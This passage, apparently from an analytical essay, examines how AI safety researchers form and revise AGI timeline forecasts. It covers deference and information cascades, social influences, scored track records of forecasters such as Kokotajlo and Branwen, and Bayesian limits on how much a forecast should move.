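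TsviBT answered that you can tell the difference in conversation, because people who have really worked on the question have examples they have analysed, open questions, and sensible ideas about what would change their minds. TsviBT had met several people like this and still thought they were wrong, but said that many others had nothing to add to the standard arguments.

This may be a better test than asking people whether they defer, because they may not know. But someone who assessed the arguments years ago and has forgotten the details could be wrongly counted as deferring. Even Lifland, who forecasts AI professionally, can't remember exactly why he moved his median in mid-2024. TsviBT acknowledged speaking from "informed priors and impressions", so there is no way to tell how many people would fail the test.

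The person who had replied to TsviBT also gave a reason for short timelines, which was that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 seemed to show how to build a superintelligent scientist. A third participant countered that the models showed superhuman performance was possible on a narrower class of tasks, perhaps short ones that are easy to check and need little new thinking. At least these two participants could discuss the evidence in detail.

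Others thought the charge applied to almost any belief that is hard to verify, and that people in a fast-growing field have to specialise. TsviBT partly agreed, but replied that daily life corrects many beliefs. For example, people who find mould on wet clothes a few times learn not to leave them out. Nobody gets that kind of repeated feedback about the date of AGI, yet a great many people's decisions depend on it.

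In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, TsviBT was reluctant to give any probabilities, partly because they contribute to information cascades. A probability also mixes things the forecaster has thought about with things they haven't, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in 15 years.

Someone who hears "40% by 2030" usually can't work out how much of that estimate came from the speaker's own evidence, unless the speaker also says whom they deferred to, as Clarke recommended. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that cascades generally don't form when people can choose from a continuous range, but in their model everyone can work this out, so the finding may not apply to timeline estimates.

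### Place, status, money and recruitment

Critics have also described ways the community's social life could shorten timelines. These accounts are impressions, and none of them measures the effect.

A commenter on Raemon's post described a group of depressed rationalists (members of the community around LessWrong) in Berkeley trying to work out what to do about AI. They could win social approval by taking the risk seriously, and the commenter feared that their self-esteem would come to depend on it. The comment was mainly about burnout, but people in that position would also risk losing approval and self-esteem if they decided that AGI was far away. The commenter advised studying AI at a distance from the others and keeping a separate group of friends.

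People who live far from AI safety hubs have fewer chances to discuss timelines in person. A software developer in the American Bible Belt replied to the same post that they had nobody to discuss plans with and met no one who would take the subject seriously. Gaensbauer didn't live in the Bay Area either, and had to ask most of those unanswered questions online. People in Berkeley or London can ask a forecaster for the reasons in person, which makes it easier both to check a view and to absorb it. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, commented on Cotra's essay about METR's Anthropic report shortly before they published their own new forecasts in November 2026.

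**Status.** In a 2017 LessWrong discussion, one reader complained that Yudkowsky had the status of a guru, and that people welcomed disagreement with him only from other high-status members. The reader feared that doubters would drift away and leave the group more uniform. The complaint appeared under an essay criticising Yudkowsky, which the site's moderators had featured. One moderator said good counterarguments to him were rarer than they would like. This shows the moderators wanted dissent, but the essay's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, was already well known in the community.

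Low status can also lead people to ignore someone, which a commenter on Clarke's post called anti-deference. If Gary Marcus argues that deep learning can't lead to AGI, and nobody in the community respects him, people may become even more confident that AGI is near. They may also neglect fields with few ties to the community, such as cognitive science and the history of technology.

Attention can mislead people too, because surprising predictions spread further. One participant in a forum discussion had heard almost entirely from people worried about AGI in the next few years. They were surprised when someone else said that most of the people that person knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. That range is consistent with the median of 2033 among safety leaders in February 2026. A newcomer who tries to defer to the community as a whole could therefore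 end up with an earlier date than most of its members hold. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the head of PauseAI US says that timelines can be "super scary" to new people without helping them to act.

TsviBT had talked to more than five funders in or near the community about enhancing human intelligence, which would take decades to pay off. All of them said such work didn't matter because timelines were short. This is direct testimony about what funders say, but it comes from a handful of conversations, and some funders may have cited short timelines as a polite way to turn down the idea. Yudkowsky made the opposite complaint about Open Philanthropy, that its long timelines decided where the money went. If both are right, funders can push opinion in either direction, depending on what they believe.

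**Recruitment.** Selection could reinforce deference and peer influence. One EA Forum essay argued that people who join the field because they feel AGI is close later become senior, set research agendas and fund people who share their outlook, which newcomers then adopt. It added that people with this outlook tend to see outsiders as uninformed, biased or unable to face the truth, which would make criticism easier to dismiss.

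The author said the essay was based on "vibes" from several years of talking to people in AI safety. Someone with experience of the wider field disagreed. They had often heard researchers there say only that a catastrophe was likely enough to be worth trying to prevent. These researchers also seemed to worry about war, pandemics and inequality. The author accepted that the essay's description applied only to AI safety researchers within effective altruism.

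The pattern may be older than the current wave of short timelines. A participant in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an EA Forum discussion with the researcher Ben Garfinkel, remembered that many effective altruists concerned with the long-term future had once felt that short timelines were more likely than not. The participant thought something had gone wrong with the community's reasoning but wasn't sure what. One suggestion in the discussion was that everyone had deferred to everyone else.

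### Kokotajlo's opposite claim

In a discussion after Cotra's 2020 report, someone objected to Kokotajlo calling 20 years or more a "long" timeline. The objector thought the label made a radical view sound like the consensus, and was especially worried about information cascades because hardly anyone had published a solid defence of that view. Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a serious problem, but thought they made timelines too long. He added that calling ten years "short" was just as loaded, and they agreed to use numbers instead.

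He offered three pieces of evidence that cascades had lengthened timelines, and called the first two weak. One was a poll attached to an essay about what AI developers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power. The poll asked people for their "inside view", or independent impression, and for their overall view after considering other people's opinions. Their inside views implied notably shorter timelines, so if people answered accurately, deference was making their timelines longer.

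Kokotajlo also argued that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, or were evasive about their reasons because they thought the information was dangerous. He added that short timelines carried more stigma because the wider public considered them crazier than long ones.

The poll makes the right comparison for this question, between each person's own view and their view after deferring. But its respondents were readers of an essay arguing for short timelines, and it evidently missed some of the people who disagreed with Kokotajlo. He later added that, contrary to what the poll suggested, he had found at least a few people who were much less confident that so much computing power would be enough for transformative AI.

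The gap also doesn't prove that there was a cascade. Someone who expected AGI in ten years might have moved their overall view later because surveys of AI researchers gave much later dates. This deference is an error only if they gave the surveys too much weight or counted the same opinion twice. Double-counting can exaggerate a case for long timelines as easily as one for short timelines. If a source cuts Maya's original odds to a third, her probability should fall from 20% to about 8%, but if she counts the source five times, it falls to 0.1%.

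Kokotajlo and the critics could each have been right at different times. Around 2021, someone who deferred to a well-known forecast would probably have chosen Cotra's 2050, but by 2022 Cotra was under social pressure to give an earlier date. Many of the community's prominent forecasters now expect AGI much sooner, so deferring to them could shorten timelines today. Repeating Kokotajlo's two questions with a representative sample of safety researchers would show whether it does.

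## Trust earned by accurate early forecasts

For people who defer to others on timelines, a forecaster's record is a better guide to whom to trust than status or friendship. Kokotajlo, one of the people named most often in the 2022 survey, had published a detailed forecast in 2021, and much of it came true. In 2020, the essayist Gwern Branwen had argued that language models would become more capable as developers made them larger. Both predicted AI progress better than most experts did. But most of their successes followed from one correct judgement about scaling, so they are weaker evidence about the date of AGI than their number suggests.

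### Branwen on scaling

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. It could learn a new task from a few examples, although nobody had trained it specifically to do that. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that simple neural networks would keep gaining such abilities if developers gave them enough data and computation.

He relied partly on a regularity in how well models predict text:

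Prediction error ≈ 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

Here *C* is training computation, in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 units, which gives an error of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation would lower the error to 1.24. Nobody can use the formula to predict which abilities a lower error would bring, and Branwen admitted that he didn't know. He also gave no date for AGI.

Branwen was right that scaling would keep working, but wrong about how companies would respond. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he correctly expected AI to master video and music, and suggested that mathematics might bring a surprise, but he expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later and set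 off a race to release competitors. Branwen later called this his most important wrong prediction.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge quickly from the story. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the results with him.

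| Year in the essay | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI revenue can repay training costs within about a year | Right; OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | Right, but the controls came in 2022 |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong; the shortage got worse and most factories were late |
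| 2024 to 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate territories | Mostly wrong |
| 2025 | Developers focus on running models for longer before they answer | Right |
| 2025 | AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy, and this leads to useful agents | An AI played well in 2022, but agents came from training on coding, mathematics and web research |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do valuable work | Right |

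*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scored 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly results add up to 19 correct, nine partly correct or ambiguous, and seven wrong. Five of the seven errors concerned 2024, the last year scored. Technical claims were more accurate than claims about society.

The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who worked with Kokotajlo. Another grader might have reached a different total. For example, the grader was especially impressed by the forecast that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, but Collier counted it as a miss, and Kokotajlo agreed.

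Kokotajlo even predicted that short timelines would spread. In his forecast for 2023, almost half the people worried about AI risk think a point of no return will probably come by 2030, partly because of new arguments and partly because talking to chatbots is uncanny. Short timelines did spread, but he may have overestimated how widely. In February 2026, only 22% of the safety leaders polled thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2030, although a point of no return could come before AGI.

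The essay made his reputation. OpenAI hired him about a year later, and Astral Codex Ten introduced *AI 2027* with the claim that he had got everything right, followed by a list of exceptions. The summary of *AI 2027*, which Manuel copied to the EA Forum, cites "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued for years about whether AI progress would be sudden or gradual. In November 2021 they found a disagreement they could test by 2025, about whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

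Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano worked out that if AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it didn't, they should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable to change one's trust very little.

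In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, which was just enough for gold. Christiano accepted the result. Yudkowsky's forecast had been closer, but he too had thought gold was unlikely.

The margin was also partly luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed. Christiano had separately given AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which these models did not solve. The result also depended on how hard companies tried. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that three people at OpenAI took on the challenge only a few months before the contest.

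The medal was better evidence about AI than about the two forecasters. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, so he could shorten his timelines considerably after the result without deferring to Yudkowsky.

### Scoring the later scenarios

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. The group estimated that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the rapid takeoff it had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If growth in computing power and staff slowed as expected, those dates would move back about another year.

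OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. The leading company was also three to nine months ahead in the scenario, but at most two months ahead in reality.

Any single figure for the pace depends on debatable choices. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, and counting every prediction equally would have raised the average to 75%. Task horizons were growing at 104% of the predicted pace when measured against the group's model, but at 66% when measured against the mistaken graph the authors had shared. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70–90%.

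The authors graded their own work, and measures they didn't choose can give a worse result. Naam calculates that the scenario's task horizons were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside the companies.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has a shorter record. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

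### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated that progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts were mostly faster than the average, and several were still too slow:

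| Measure | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Lower than Todd's | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Well below Todd's | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% task horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
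| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading AI companies by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

Todd counted the first two as clear misses and thought the other three were within the ranges he had given. Only his revenue forecast might turn out to have been too optimistic.

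The largest error was in mathematics. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median AI researcher had expected. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd attributes part of his error to the speed-up in AI progress that began in 2024. He didn't know whether it would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. Scores usually follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score can be closer to success than it appears.

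Some forecasts were about right or too high. In a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best model got 81%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Nearly everyone did, however, underestimate what AI would be able to do by late 2026.

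### How much trust a record earns

Suppose Ada gave a 70% chance to each of five events and Ben gave each 35%, and that all five happened. If the events were independent, Ada gave the whole set a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and Ben gave it 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. The evidence favours Ada by 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

Now suppose that all five events would happen if scaling continued to work and none would happen if it didn't. Ada's 70% and Ben's 35% are then the probabilities they gave to scaling continuing to work. They disagreed about only one thing, so the evidence favours Ada by only 2 to 1. If the five events depended on two separate developments, it would favour her by 4 to 1.

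| Starting odds that Ada is the better guide | After five independent events | After five events with one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 (50%) | 32 to 1 (97%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| 1 to 10 (9%) | 32 to 10 (76%) | 2 to 10 (17%) |

A sceptic who starts at odds of 1 to 10 should therefore come to trust Ada in one case but not the other, even though her list of correct forecasts looks the same in both.

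A tournament held in 2022 provides real numbers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the chances that superforecasters and AI experts gave to four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
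| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved in the same three years. If winning the olympiad gold meant that AI was certain to achieve the other three as well, only the last row matters, and the ratio is less than 4 to 1. The correct ratio is probably between these two.

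Kokotajlo's record deserves more than minimal credit, because someone could have believed in scaling in 2021 without foreseeing export controls or developers letting models run longer before answering. But his forecasts of better chatbots, higher revenue and useful assistants largely depended on the same development, so his 19 correct claims count as far fewer than 19 independent successes.

People also hear about forecasters because they were right. Suppose that 200 people each make five independent yes-or-no predictions. Ten are skilled enough to be right 70% of the time, and the other 190 toss a coin, which gives each of them a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. We should expect about 1.7 perfect records among the skilled forecasters and 5.9 among the others, so someone with a perfect record has about a 22% chance of being skilled. That is much higher than the 5% chance for a person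 picked at random, but the record still probably came from luck.

Even more people can be right by luck when their forecasts rest on the same assumption. If 30 of the 200 base all their forecasts on scaling working, and it does, all 30 will have perfect records.

The number of forecasters matters because most failed forecasts go unnoticed. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (2023) revisits its writer's 2020 Facebook forecast that AGI was one to three years away. The writer had been persuaded by Branwen's argument that tests can prove a model has an ability but can't prove it lacks one. People kept finding ways to make GPT-3 do things it had supposedly been unable to do. That was a good reason not to dismiss language models, but not a reason to expect AGI by 2023. Without the later post, few people would have known about this failed forecast.

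Kokotajlo's success is harder to explain by selection than a few lucky guesses would be. He published a long forecast before the events, and challenged anyone who criticised it in hindsight to produce one of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. Few people had written anything comparable, so his forecast was not picked from hundreds of similar attempts for being accurate.

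### From benchmarks to AGI

Forecasting benchmark scores is a different task from predicting when AGI will arrive. A benchmark forecaster can extend a trend by a year or two and soon find out whether it held. Someone predicting AGI's arrival also has to judge which abilities are still missing and how hard they will be to develop, and cannot check that judgement directly against past results.

The tournament gives little support for assuming that people with one skill also have the other. Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various long-term catastrophes were. These views were about risk rather than the date of AGI, but they required similar speculation about things that had never happened.

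The tournament also shows that a forecaster who always expects fast progress can look skilled in a field that happens to be moving fast. Experts in AI expected faster progress in their field than superforecasters did, and were more accurate. Experts in climate technology were also more optimistic about their field than superforecasters, but were less accurate. For example, they expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

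Kokotajlo told Collier that his earlier success should change her view of *AI 2027* by an amount that was "not zero, but not infinite". The 2021 essay covered the steps from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. *AI 2027* covered fewer years but predicted a larger technological advance, to huge teams of AIs, systems that learn continually, new designs and AI that rapidly improves itself. Getting the earlier steps right is some evidence that he understands what drives progress, but the later steps could involve new obstacles.

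Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats impressive forecasting records as a reason to take predictions of imminent superintelligence seriously. He also separates each prediction into a claim about direction and a claim about speed and scale. The records support the claims about direction better. They show that people who expected general, useful AI from language models were right when many experts dismissed them, but they don't show whether AI that automates research will arrive in 2027 or 2035. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to 2030 during 2025, so even someone who trusted him completely would have had to keep changing the date.

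Todd's result for company leaders has the same limit. Allowing up to 18 months for their six-month forecasts would have worked well. Allowing up to three times as long for Anthropic's March 2025 prediction of powerful AI by the end of 2026 gives any date up to mid-2030. But the leaders earned that record on short forecasts, and Kokotajlo says Dario Amodei and a few others at AI companies had expected AGI to have arrived already.

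### Whether deference paid off

Nobody has tracked people who deferred to early forecasters and compared them with people who didn't, so we can only compare the advice that was available.

People who trusted the early forecasters clearly had more accurate expectations of what language models would be able to do. A reader who trusted Branwen in 2020 would have expected larger models to gain new abilities, while one who preferred *larger language models may disappoint you*, an early reply to arguments like his, would have expected them not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Someone who deferred to superforecasters in 2022 would have thought an olympiad gold nearly impossible, while someone who deferred to Yudkowsky would have given it about one chance in six.

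People could also have done fairly well without trusting any individual. Across all the tournament's questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, which suggests that averaging several good forecasters is safer than following the one with the best story. However, averaging didn't correct the superforecasters' AI forecasts, because most of them were wrong in the same direction.

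It's too early to compare forecasters on the date of AGI, except those whose deadlines have passed, such as the person who expected it by 2023. Following Kokotajlo would have helped people most in 2021, before he had a record of accurate forecasts. By the time he had one, people were using it to decide whether to trust him about a harder question.

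## Whether shifts in timelines followed the evidence

Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Cotra have revised their dates many times, and people who defer to them have had to revise theirs too. If the forecasters were responding to evidence, their dates should have moved soon after surprising results, in the direction of the surprise. Most published revisions fit this pattern. But the largest ones, in 2020, have no recorded reason, and AI researchers in general have been slow to revise their timelines.

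### Forecasts beside results

Few people have published comparable forecasts over several years. The longest personal series are Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, which the AI Futures Project collected. Parts of them are reconstructions. In early 2020, for example, Kokotajlo gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which Lifland later interpreted as a median of about 2050. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked with Lifland on the forecasts for *AI 2027*, gives a shorter series in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (Nikola, 2024) and in later notes and comments on it.

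Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who takes part, has two questions about AGI. One is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can do four particular tasks. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) warned that AI could almost do these tasks already, and that a system able to do them still couldn't automate all human work. The other question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has stricter criteria.

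| Results | Forecaster and milestone | Change in median | Timing and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2020 | After; no reason on record |
| | Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 2051 in early 2020 to 2032 in August 2020 | After; no reason on record |
| No GPT-4 yet (2021) | Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2032 to 2047 in October 2021 | A reader suggested the wait for GPT-4 |
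| New language models (2022) | Metaculus, weakly general AI | About 2042 to 2036 in April 2022 | Soon after; probably new papers |
| | Lifland, AGI | 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022 | After; test scores beat his predictions |
| | Cotra, transformative AI | 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022 | After; mainly a less demanding milestone |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2029 to 2027 in December 2022 | Just after ChatGPT; he had joined OpenAI |
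| | Lifland, AGI | 2050 to 2038 in January 2024 | Ten months after GPT-4; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Reasoning models (late 2024) | Jurkovic, AGI | 2027, almost unchanged | Already short before the results |
| | Lifland, AGI | 2035 in mid-2024 to 2032 in December 2024 | During; a draft model and high scores on research tasks |
| | Metaculus, general AI | January 2032 in December 2024 to April 2030 in February 2025 | After; no reason on record |
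| Slower-seeming progress (2025) | Kokotajlo, AGI | 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026 | Began six months before GPT-5; mostly modelling |
| | Jurkovic, AGI | 2027 to about 2030 in November 2025 | After; AI had less effect than expected |
| | Metaculus, general AI | April 2030 to November 2033 in January 2026 | During; no reason on record |
| Coding agents (from November 2025) | Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid 2028 in April 2026 | After; faster growth in task horizons |
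| | Metaculus, general AI | November 2033 to November 2030 in July 2026 | After; no reason on record |
| Mathematics (September 2026) and METR's Anthropic report (November 2026) | Lifland, Superhuman AI Researcher | 2030 or later to 2027 in November 2026 | Five days after the report, his main reason |

Nearly every change came after a result that could justify it, but notable results have come every few months since 2022, so almost any revision would follow one. Cases where a forecaster had said beforehand what to expect are more telling. Lifland had predicted scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and he moved his median after AI beat those predictions. Jurkovic expected a score of about 85% on SWE-bench, the software-repair test, by the end of June 2025. The best model fell about ten points short, and Jurkovic later named overly bullish predictions for 2025 as a reason for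 moving to a later date.

The largest shift by an individual is much harder to assess. Kokotajlo shortened his median timeline by 20 years during 2020, between one forecast made before GPT-3's release and another made after it, but the published history doesn't include his reason. The two forecasts were also for different events, since the earlier one was for AGI and the later one was for a point of no return.

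### Why a median can drift

A forecaster's median can move predictably even if she makes no mistake. The invented forecaster described earlier had a median of 2031 at the end of 2026. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, she must drop the 26% she gave to 2027 and 2028 and scale up the rest, which moves her median to 2036. She had already thought this delay was 74% likely. If we include the cases in which AGI does arrive in those two years, the average of her possible medians is about 2034, still later than 2031.

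Her probability for a fixed event behaves differently. She gives a 52% chance of AGI by the end of 2031. By the end of 2028 that number will have risen to 100% if AGI has arrived and fallen to 35% if it hasn't:

0.26 × 100% + 0.74 × 35% ≈ 52%

A forecaster can predict that her estimate will probably fall, but the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals her current estimate. If the average were higher or lower, she would already have a reason to change her forecast.

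People often state this rule too strongly. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) states as a principle that good reasoners can't predict which direction their views will move. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had called that a misconception in a May 2023 essay. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result, should expect to become slightly more confident. The 1% chance of dropping to zero balances the likely small rise.

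In Carlsmith's other example, a passenger on a riverboat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and that one waterfall in ten is deadly, so they estimate the risk of death at 8%. A mile downstream, the passenger will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They should therefore be 80% confident of seeing no sign and raising their estimate to 10%. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks progress will probably continue, but might visibly stall, can expect to move their forecast a little earlier each year that it doesn't stall.

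### Reacting to what one already expected

Carlsmith was mainly concerned with how people judge the risk of catastrophe, but his argument also applies to timelines. He noticed that people became much more worried after trying a new model, even if they had expected it to be that good. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But if they haven't really imagined using the model, they might say 10% now and jump to 50% when it arrives.

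He thought he had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These numbers implied that he would be about 92% confident of a good outcome once such systems existed, but on reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that.

But people shouldn't always adopt the view they expect to hold later. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will overestimate the chance of a crash once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate today. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he calls this a judgement.

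His argument also limits how far a forecast is likely to rise. Forecasters should see at most a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will later be *x* times as high. Otherwise, the average of their possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, would exceed their current one. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance should see at most a one in five chance of ever giving it 50%.

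### How much movement is too much

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a rule for how much a probability should move in total, counting changes in both directions. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the probability *p*, and uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly, the two match on average:

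E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

E means the average over everything that might happen, and T is the time of the last forecast. In each step, the forecast moves from *p* to a new probability *q* whose average is *p*. The average squared change is E[q²] − p². The average fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)], which simplifies to the same expression. Adding up the steps gives the rule.

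Someone waiting for two coin tosses starts by giving two heads a 25% chance, so her uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, her probability falls to zero and her total movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, her probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

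This rule applies only to a series of probabilities for one fixed event, and most published timelines are dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could come from someone who updates perfectly, because nothing limits how far apart the possible outcomes are.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has published a short series of estimates of the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. His latest was "a bit below 30%", which appears in the table as 29%.

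| Forecast made | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | | 0.188 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.010 | 0.128 |
| April 2026 | 29% | 0.020 | 0.206 |

Greenblatt's total movement is 0.030, while his uncertainty has risen by 0.018. Under the rule, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average, so he has moved more than average for what he has learned. But a single path is little evidence that he made a mistake, since the person watching the coins also moves more than average whenever the first one lands heads, even though she updates correctly.

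A single series of forecasts would have to move far more than Greenblatt's did before we could reject the hypothesis that the forecaster was reasoning well. By Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, a forecaster who reasons well has at most a 5% chance of movement reaching 20 times the initial uncertainty. Greenblatt would have to switch between 15% and 29% about 190 times to reach that threshold. Their sharper tests lower it, but not nearly enough to matter here. For a test that pools many forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about a hundred series like his.

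In the pooled test, more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events moved their probabilities 20% too much on average. It would be unsurprising if people forecasting AI also overreacted somewhat, but nobody has published enough probabilities to check.

### Signs of herding

Metaculus provides the best case that opinion moved faster than the evidence. When its forecast date for weakly general AI moved six years earlier in April 2022, the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. One commenter suspected that the new papers had caused attention and panic on LessWrong, and couldn't tell whether the new forecasters had thought carefully or followed others. Another asked whether the existing forecasters had changed their minds at all.

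The Metaculus date for weakly general AI might have fallen because new forecasters joined, not because existing ones changed their minds. Suppose that Metaculus took a simple median and that 70 newcomers joined the original 284 forecasters, all giving early dates. The median forecaster among the 354 would then be about the 107th earliest of the original 284. If that person had already expected weakly general AI in 2036, the date would have fallen by six years without anyone revising a forecast. Metaculus combines forecasts in a more complicated way, but changes in who takes part can still move the date.

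Forecasts on the same question also show that a shift to earlier dates can go too far. Ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported a date a little over two years away. A few months later, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a date of January 2026. Both dates passed, and in July 2026 the Metaculus forecast was September 2027. A median forecast should be too early half the time, so one miss isn't proof of herding. The question also requires one system to do all four tasks, and developers may have had little reason to build such a system.

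Lifland's record is more ambiguous. The gap between his median and Kokotajlo's shrank from about 31 years in 2021 to four in January 2026, and almost all of the change was in Lifland's median, as it would have been if he had deferred to his colleague. But his median had already moved from 2060 to 2038 by January 2024, when the two were only starting to draft *AI 2027*. Over the next two years, while they worked together, it moved just three years earlier. Lifland says that spending time with people who had shorter timelines affected him in mid-2024, but that accounts for at most those three years of his 25-year shift.

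### Signs of a timely response

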